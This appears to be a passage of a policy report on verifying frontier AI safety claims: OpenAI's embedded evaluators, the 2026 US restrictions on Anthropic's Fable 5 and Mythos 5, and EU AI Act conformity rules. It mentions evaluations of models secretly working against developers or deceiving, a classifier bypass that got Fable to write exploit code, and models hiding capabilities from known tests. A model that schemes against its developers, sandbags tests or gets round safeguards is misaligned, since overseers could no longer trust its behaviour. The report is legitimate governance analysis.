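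OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce has six weeks to judge OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

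These teams get access to valuable material, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, but they have less access than employees do. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the teams can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

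In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi makes the more serious criticism that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Homewood and colleagues' compliance reviews are meant to answer that question, and a licensing authority would want it answered.

Apollo's terms also show how independent evidence can end up depending on the company's word. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it by other means. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to attest, which would at least warn readers, but the rule is still weakest for facts that only an employee could reveal.

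Employees may not volunteer information to assessors. OpenAI dismissed three staff members for what it called mishandling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

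### Secrets, scarce experts and delay

Outside reviewers might leak secrets, and Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest familiar precautions, such as logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room. Banks and cloud companies already undergo outside security reviews, which can also reveal weaknesses before a thief finds them. Many compliance questions are about records and approvals, so a reviewer could answer them without a copy of the model weights.

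Trade secrets are hard to protect without also hiding important evidence. A source told Reuters, for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that the information developers regard as valuable property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators it has worked with before control what they publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. A licensing authority could avoid most of this problem by reading the full report in confidence. It would then not have to rely on the developer's word, though the public would have to trust its judgment.

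Some precautions also make the evidence worse. The companies have discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams at work, but few people will report a problem in front of a colleague. They have also discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once, which would shrink an already small pool of experts.

That shortage affects both camps. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Even good evaluators can run out of time. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

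The tests themselves are also weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether results mean much outside the settings tested. Certificates have the same problem, since certifiers have no better tests. If anything, this strengthens the case for looking at the evidence, because a certificate doesn't show how narrow the tests were.

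Delay is a more practical objection. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the pseudonymous writer amuse imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. The shortage would effectively ban building. Gottheimer's deadline prevents such a wait, but sometimes allows a model to be released without a finished review. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that its extra assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the research centres already have staff and government contracts.

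Evaluators who work inside a company could avoid much of the delay by starting during training. Annual reviews of how the company follows its framework don't have to delay each release either. But neither approach will save much time if the company changes the model just before release and someone has to repeat the important tests.

### Governments with favourites

A government that can hold back a model could use that power to help one company or punish another. Hatheway warned in May 2026 that a federal review staffed by intelligence agencies and influenced by large technology companies would be no better than leaving decisions to a few executives. The same worry applies to the choice of trusted partners, the organisations that get early access to a frontier model. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the executive order sets no public criteria for choosing them, so a company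 the government rejects can't show that it was eligible.

The Federation would have NIST publish criteria based on what each organisation does. For decisions about the models themselves, it proposes separating the assessor from the deciding agency. This would make favouritism harder to hide, because officials would have to overrule someone else's finding. The FRONTIER Act goes further on appeals. According to amuse, it would allow administrative review of emergency restrictions, and limited court review.

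An appeal is of little use if nobody outside the government can see why a model failed. Some results must stay secret for security reasons, but a judge or a second assessor with security clearance could examine them. Without such a review, a developer refused permission would have to take the government's word for the result, just as the government would have to take a developer's word under self-attestation.

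## What reopened access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 so tightly that the company switched them off. Commerce lifted the restrictions 18 days later. No published standard said how safe the models had to be, so Commerce could decide for itself what evidence to accept. The episode is therefore a rare record of the evidence that satisfied an authority in practice.

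### An order that disclaims licensing

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the restrictions. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, determines whether a model scores above the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

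The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together.

All of this concerns what a model can do. A high score on a hacking benchmark shows that a model would be dangerous if misused, but not whether its developer follows its own safety framework or obeys the law. The order doesn't call for developers to sign or prove anything about their compliance.

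The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing them. But it leaves intact any powers agencies have under other laws, including Commerce's existing power to control exports.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the general public and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. About 200 firms had access through the programme in early June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

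Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that testers including the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. But researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, then found a narrower way around the safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

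Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) cites a Politico report that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Dario Amodei resisted. Officials say the company failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This rule covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality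 in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic complied, but it disputed the importance of the bypass. It said less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. In its view, this was routine defensive work that Fable blocked only because Anthropic had set the classifiers to refuse many harmless requests as a safety margin. CyberScoop reports that some outside experts also disagreed with the government, saying the research had not shown anyone reaching the dangerous new capabilities that worried officials.

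Anthropic's comparison is useful evidence because anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it. It shows that the results in the report were unremarkable, but not what a more persistent attacker might have achieved with the same technique. On that point, the public has only Anthropic's assurance that the technique exposed no Mythos-level capabilities. The company's account also changed somewhat. On 12 June it described a demonstration that had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it mentioned the exploit code only in its later post.

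The government's case was even harder to examine. Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the restrictions had not had an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). A congressional letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), called the action a significant new application of export-control powers.

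On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but the government could name every organisation that would use it. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so officials would have to rely on its safeguards when strangers used it.

Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

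### What supported the withdrawal

In a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the decision to the Bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks". In export control, diversion means a product reaches someone who isn't supposed to have it. Commerce doesn't appear to have published the evaluation. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was still unclear which technical or policy changes had satisfied the department, particularly on access by foreign nationals.

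Three kinds of support for the decision have nonetheless become public, at least in outline.

| Support | Who produced it | How the public knows of it | What remains unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments about future conduct | Anthropic | Anthropic's own post, and press reports of Commerce's letters | How Commerce would judge a breach |
| A new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | Anthropic's own post | The number and variety of attempts |
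| Tests of the old and new safeguards | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | One sentence in Anthropic's post | The methods, results and CAISI's own wording |

Anthropic's commitments are the best documented of the three. In a letter of 30 June seen by Reuters, Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

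Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It promised to give designated government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so the partners could run their own tests before broad release. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to supply staff and computing power for joint research.

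These promises resemble self-attestation backed by a large penalty. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Commerce had just shown that it could take the company's best models off the market in an evening. But when Anthropic promised in June to find and report security problems, it didn't yet know about the break-ins it disclosed a month later.

The promise of early access is worth more than an ordinary promise because the government could collect its own evidence on the next model. But the promise can't show that Fable was safe to release on 30 June.

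The figure of over 99% for Fable comes from Anthropic and covers only the specific technique in Amazon's report, so the classifier's performance against other methods remains unknown. According to Anthropic, the few responses that got through weren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

CAISI's tests are the only independent evidence among the three. The center had no stake in Fable's sales, though it is part of the Commerce Department, which would decide whether to lift the restrictions. It was already testing frontier models. In May, Commerce had announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

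Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published these results, so the public knows CAISI's opinion only from Anthropic, the company it was assessing. The passages of Lutnick's letters and posts quoted in the press don't mention CAISI either.

Even if Anthropic's summary is accurate, it doesn't explain the decision very well. CAISI apparently thought highly of both the safeguards in place when Commerce imposed the restrictions and those in place when it lifted them. Commerce couldn't have concluded from equally favourable assessments that the problem was now fixed. The one-sentence summary doesn't distinguish between the two versions, though the full results may well do so, perhaps by showing how each performed against Amazon's technique.

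For anyone outside the government, the withdrawal is much like a certificate, because it shows that an authority was satisfied but not why. A foreign regulator or an insurer can't tell whether Commerce decided that the bypass had always been harmless, that the new classifier had fixed it, or that Anthropic's promise to cooperate was enough. The last is plausible because the company was in a long dispute with the Pentagon and both sides had reasons to want a truce. Only the first two explanations would give an insurer reason to worry less about the model.

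The authority had a government laboratory available to test the model, while the public had to rely almost entirely on the developer's description of the results. No private certifier's statement is among the known grounds for reopening access, so the case doesn't show that an authority would accept third-party certification in place of evidence.

Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be before a government should act. Anthropic is now drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. An outside assessor could check scores like these, which would be better than a dispute between two parties who describe the evidence differently. But the developers are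 writing the test themselves. A bypass that achieves only what weaker models can already do would score low on the first criterion, in line with Anthropic's own argument in June.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it instead released the model to a small group of partners on 26 June, the day Mythos returned. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI saying that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Wingrove and Metz report that the government approved the partners. If OpenAI merely sent officials a list, it was choosing and vouching for its own customers, but if officials had to approve the list, they were in effect licensing those customers.

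The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress quotes. The Center's account mentions no test result or commitment behind the clearance, so the public knows even less about this decision than about Fable's.

By the start of August, the agencies had finished the framework that the executive order called for. Officials briefed invited companies on it on 4 August and decided not to publish it, so the available descriptions come from people who were briefed. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single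 office in charge.

The companies also heard that they should submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. Testing these models would be more relevant to what customers get, but any serious problem would be found after the developer had finished most of its work and was keen to launch.

The access logs are the only records described here that an outsider could later use to check whether someone followed the rules. They would show who had accessed the model during the review, which is useful if the model leaks, but not how it performed in the tests or why officials approved it.

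Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are outside the framework. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering including them. The exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, since a developer can't recall weights that people have already copied, and a review before release would be the last chance to stop a dangerous open model. But a voluntary American process has little to offer Chinese developers, who publish many of the leading open models. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", which don't matter to China.

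Even the companies in the meeting have trouble saying what the rules are. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reports that officials didn't let them photograph or scan the final text, so they are essentially working from memory. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry, "you know what I mean".

Private certification is almost impossible because the government's review uses classified benchmarks and an unpublished framework. A certifier without a security clearance could certify that a model meets some other standard, but it couldn't say whether the model would pass the government's review.

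Smaller companies have the same problem. Semafor reported industry concerns that firms that weren't briefed may stay out because they don't know enough about the process. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers largely missed the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework. The hacking tests should be classified because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to hide what it can do. It is much less obvious why the definition of a covered model, or the list of documents a developer must submit, should be secret.

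### What trusted partners have to show

The executive order offers trusted partners early access to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It gives no public criteria for choosing the partners, as the Federation of American Scientists complained. After the August meetings, it was still unclear who would qualify, or whether any foreign government could.

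The developers and the government have put together at least three groups of such partners, apparently in a different way each time. Anthropic itself invited the members of Glasswing. Lutnick approved the organisations that regained access to Mythos in June and listed them in an annex to his letter. For the GPT-5.6 preview, accounts differ on whether OpenAI informed the government or sought its approval.

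The published material includes no requirement that a partner attest to anything. Axios quotes Lutnick's June letter at some length. The quoted passages remove the licence requirement for the listed organisations and their foreign employees, and let Lutnick change the list "at any time". They set no conditions on how an organisation uses the model, protects its accounts or reports misuse. There may be such conditions in Anthropic's contracts, the unquoted parts of the letter or the annex, but neither the public nor other companies that would like to qualify can see them.

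This is a serious gap, because diversion risk depends on the partner as well as the developer. Suppose a bank on the list gives 500 employees access to Mythos 5 and an intruder steals one of their passwords. Excellent classifiers and a flawless development process at Anthropic would do little to help, particularly since Mythos has fewer safeguards. The government would want to know who in the bank can use the model, whether the bank keeps logs, and how quickly it would notice an intruder.

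Anthropic had shut everything down because it couldn't check the nationality of individual users. Lutnick's June letter covered the listed organisations' foreign employees, which made the check unnecessary for them. In effect, he trusted the organisations instead. This seems reasonable for a well-run company, but the authority needs some basis for thinking that the company is well run.

A signed statement from the partner might be enough for simple matters, such as a promise to use the model only for defence. If the system can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, an authority would do better to have someone inspect the partner's access controls, or at least a sample of its logs. Ordinary security certificates could save some of this work, since companies already hold them and their methods are far more settled than those for testing frontier models. The certificates would still need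 to cover the accounts and computers through which the partner uses the model.

The lack of criteria also leaves room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing the other. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. But a rejected applicant couldn't use the executive order to challenge such a decision, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

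### Voluntary cooperation or a licence

On paper, the system is voluntary. The order calls it voluntary, disclaims any mandatory licence and sets no penalty for developers that stay out. OpenAI agreed to a request when it limited GPT-5.6, and Anthropic also describes the industry-wide standard it wants to develop with the government as voluntary. Developers may also benefit from taking part, since a government that has tested a model before launch is less likely to be surprised by it afterwards.

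Critics with different politics still see a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order really set up involuntary preapproval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. The Center for American Progress, on the left, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that the president can restrict models in secret, without a clear process or court review.

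The disagreement depends on what happens to a developer that refuses. So far, the only known example is Anthropic, which reportedly declined to withdraw Fable when asked and then received an order backed by criminal penalties. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to the request it had received, and Anthropic's experience probably influenced that decision. Lutnick's language also fits the critics' reading, since he said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

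One refusal isn't much evidence, though, and this one followed a report of a specific security problem at a company already in a dispute with the government. A developer with no such report against it might be able to skip the review without consequences, but the risk would be considerable. For the leading closed models, "de facto licence" is probably the more accurate description.

It is a licence with an uncertain legal basis. Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully create a permit system without Congress or an existing statute, and that the order invokes no such statute. In June, Commerce did have a statute to rely on, because it used export-control law. But that law covers transfers to foreigners, so a government worried about American users would need a different one. The restrictions stopped Americans from using Fable only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish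 them from foreign users. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who had access to it, among other things, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the companies that had signed the White House Accord on 3 December, and that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety. The White House's account of the meeting, as CNA reports it, doesn't specify whether an auditor's findings will affect decisions to release models.

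## When EU law accepts a developer's or a certifier's word

The American review uses an unpublished framework, but the European Union sets out who must vouch for an AI system in a statute, the AI Act. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they have a sensitive use, such as hiring or policing, or serve as safety components in products such as medical devices. General-purpose AI models, which include every frontier model, have a separate chapter, enforced by the European Commission. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, changed parts of both sets of rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the amended text.

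Most developers can put a product on sale in the EU by signing their own declaration that it complies with the law. An authority can then demand the evidence behind that declaration.

### Who assesses a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The requirements cover areas including risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 43 determines who does the assessment.

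| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Non-biometric systems for recruitment, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing, migration or the courts | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems, if it has not, or if no such standards exist | A notified body |
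| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the law on that product requires |

The Act lists eight sensitive areas of use, and only one of them, biometrics, can require assessment by a notified body. Biometrics here means identifying people at a distance, sorting them by their physical traits, or reading their emotions. If the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system that needs an outside assessment, a public regulator acts as the notified body.

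The Omnibus clarifies that adding an AI safety component to a product doesn't by itself require the manufacturer to hire a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own goods if they follow harmonised standards. They can still do this when the product contains an AI safety component, but only if they have also followed standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

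The Commission can move any of the seven self-assessed areas to the notified-body route. It must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies to take over.

### What the assessor reads

Annex VI sets out the self-assessment procedure. The provider checks that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, meets the Act's rules. It reviews its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets each requirement. Then it confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

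If the provider is satisfied that the system complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for that compliance. It attaches the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database (or a national one for critical infrastructure). It keeps its paperwork available to regulators for ten years, but nobody outside the company has to read it before the first sale.

Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, an outside assessor, called a notified body, examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can see the training and test data where relevant, and can ask for further evidence. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it has to run its own. It can examine the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed. After approving the quality management system, the notified body continues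 to audit it.

A good assessment of this kind produces independent evidence. But the customer sees only the certificate, and the notified body must keep the provider's information confidential.

Providers normally choose and pay their own notified body, so they could look for a lenient one. The Act makes this harder by requiring a provider to declare that it hasn't made the same application to another body. Each notified body must also tell the others when it refuses or withdraws a certificate, and national authorities learn of refusals too. Sharing refusals is one of the Act's better features, since a refusal can be much more informative than a certificate, but notified bodies don't have to tell customers about them.

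The Omnibus adds a different arrangement for some developers that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model. If the system needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for it and delegates the work to a notified body. The developer still pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the work immediately if it is done badly, so the notified body has a reason to satisfy the Commission as well as the developer. The arrangement will rarely apply, because it excludes AI in regulated products and most other high-risk systems don't need an outside assessment.

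### How long certificates last

A notified body's certificate is valid for up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four years for the listed uses. Renewal requires a reassessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider can appeal.

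Four years is a long time in AI, where developers keep changing their models, so the Act requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". But if a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This exemption is hard to avoid, since a system that learns daily can't get a new certificate every day, but it means the certificate depends partly on the provider's forecast of how its system will change.

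The Act also covers what happens to an assessor's clients when it loses its licence, which was a problem for the proposals for licensed verifiers. A certificate can stay valid for a limited period if the national authority confirms that the system poses no risk and another notified body takes responsibility in writing and finishes its own assessment within 12 months. A regulator can therefore dismiss a bad assessor without taking all its clients' products off the market, if another body will take them on. The Commission can also investigate a notified body's competence, and can withdraw its designation if the member state doesn't act.

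### What a harmonised standard adds

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, once the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it has a presumption of conformity. Regulators treat the system as meeting the requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The presumption applies only to those requirements. If a standard covers accuracy but not human oversight, the provider still has to show that its human oversight is good enough.

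The ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that AI companies already hold don't create this presumption, because it comes only from standards listed in the Official Journal. Some cybersecurity certificates do create one, but only for the Act's cybersecurity requirements.

A regulator can rebut the presumption by examining the system. If it has good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it can evaluate the system against everything in the Act. If the system fails, the provider must fix it or take it off the market. If the provider doesn't act and the regulator bans the system, the regulator must tell the Commission whether the cause was the system or a defect in the standard. Article 82 also allows regulators to order changes to a system that complies fully but is still dangerous.

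For now, the presumption is largely theoretical. The European Commission reported a lack of harmonised standards for high-risk systems, and delays in designating the bodies that would assess them, when it proposed the Omnibus. Both problems remained when the law passed in July 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives them as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The law also added the list of codes showing which types of AI each notified body is qualified to assess. If the standards take too long, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same legal effect.

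The rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products apply from 2 August 2028. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them, if earlier checks covered the bodies' independence and competence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act itself.

Systems already on sale when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every later copy of the same model, so an employer could buy an unassessed recruitment system in 2029 if the provider had first sold it in 2027 and had not significantly changed its design since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

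### A recruitment system under the Act

Suppose that in January 2028 a company with 80 employees and a turnover of €20 million launches software that ranks job applicants. The company tests whether the software ranks women or older people unfairly, records the results in its technical documentation, and decides that they are acceptable. A director signs the declaration of conformity. The CE mark has no notified body's number next to it, so an informed buyer can tell that no notified body was involved.

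An employer that buys the software gets the instructions for use, which include accuracy figures, and can look up the software's entry in the EU database. The Act doesn't entitle the employer to the underlying test records. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the software's role in the decision and complain to the national regulator, but doesn't see the records either.

The regulator can read the documentation and obtain the training and test data, and it can get the source code if testing has proved insufficient. If the software doesn't comply, the regulator can give the company at most 15 working days to correct or withdraw it. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company this small, the maximum is the lower of the two, which is €600,000.

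If the provider were a frontier developer that had built the software on its own model, the Commission's AI Office would replace the national regulator. The Omnibus lets the Office enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff.

### Should providers assess themselves?

The best argument for self-assessment is that third-party assessment may not be available. If every recruitment, education and credit-scoring system needed a notified body, providers would have to wait for assessors that member states have been slow to designate. Small companies would suffer most from the delay and the fees. The provider also knows its system better than an outsider does, as the Frontier Model Forum argued about frontier developers.

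The potential harm from recruitment software is also more manageable than that from frontier models, and closer to the cases where a supplier's declaration is suitable, according to NIST's primer. A regulator can withdraw the software, and an employer can reconsider an application. But these remedies don't help applicants who never find out that the software treated them unfairly.

Penalties may not keep providers careful, mainly because a rejected job applicant can't detect bias that shows up only across thousands of rejections. The employer could look for a pattern but may prefer not to know. A biased system could therefore stay on sale for years without a complaint that would prompt the regulator to investigate.

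The declaration is also very weak evidence. No provider can lawfully sell a high-risk system without signing one, so careful and careless providers will both sign. The likelihood ratio in the earlier formula is therefore close to 1, and reading the declaration should barely change what a regulator believes. The documentation is much more useful, but only if somebody reads it.

The Act is also inconsistent about what happens when no harmonised standards exist. A provider of biometric systems must then use a notified body, presumably because it would otherwise be both interpreting vague requirements and judging itself against them. A provider of recruitment systems has the same conflict, yet it may assess itself whether or not standards exist.

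A provider can avoid even self-assessment if it concludes that a system in one of the listed areas isn't high-risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this conclusion and register the system, and regulators can fine it for misclassifying a system to escape the rules. The Omnibus shortened the register entry, so outsiders have slightly less information with which to question the provider's conclusion.

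Hiring an outside certifier doesn't guarantee compliance either. The PIP breast implant scandal involved a product that had a notified body. For recruitment systems, self-assessment is probably acceptable if regulators regularly check a sample of files, even when nobody has complained. The files already exist and regulators already have the power to request them, so this would cost far less than assessing every system before sale. Without such checks, self-assessment mostly establishes who will be liable if something goes wrong.

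### General-purpose models need no certificate

EU law lets a developer release a general-purpose model without a certificate, an assessment by a notified body or the Commission's permission. Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer to document how it trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models.

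Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that point. The developer must also test the model (including by attacking it), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

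These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice that describes how to meet them. According to the Commission, the Code's transparency and copyright chapters address Article 53, while its Safety and Security chapter addresses Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who led that chapter's drafting call the Code voluntary and describe the chapter as one way to comply with some of the obligations.

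A developer may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears, but according to the Omnibus, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Signing the Code shows only that the developer has made a commitment. Following it is good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still examine the developer's conduct and conclude that it broke the law. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

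The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The Code may still influence companies that never sign it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggests that its Safety and Security chapter could serve as a minimum standard of practice and shape expectations for frontier developers worldwide.

### When the Code calls for outside evaluators

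The Safety and Security chapter is the closest the EU comes to requiring independent evidence about a frontier model. Its signatories must have qualified, independent outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, with two exceptions. These evaluators should get more access to the model than a customer has. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists access to the model's internal activations, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

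Under the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip the outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the Code's process. The comparison depends partly on benchmark performance. The exemption makes sense for a minor update, where a second full evaluation might reveal nothing new. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and may miss a new weakness that an outside evaluator would have found.

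The other exception applies when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A developer that still finds nobody has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Few organisations can do this work, so the exception could matter a good deal. It would also be easy to abuse, because a developer that offered poor terms or impossible deadlines might attract no applicants. The Commission would need to check the terms as well as the length of the search.

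Even when the evaluation goes ahead, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether to release the model. The evaluator gives the developer its results but cannot veto either decision.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission can check a developer's claims under Articles 91 and 92, which it has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before sending the request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer.

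Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, either to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this and can request access to the model through an API (the interface other software uses to reach it) or other technical means, including source code.

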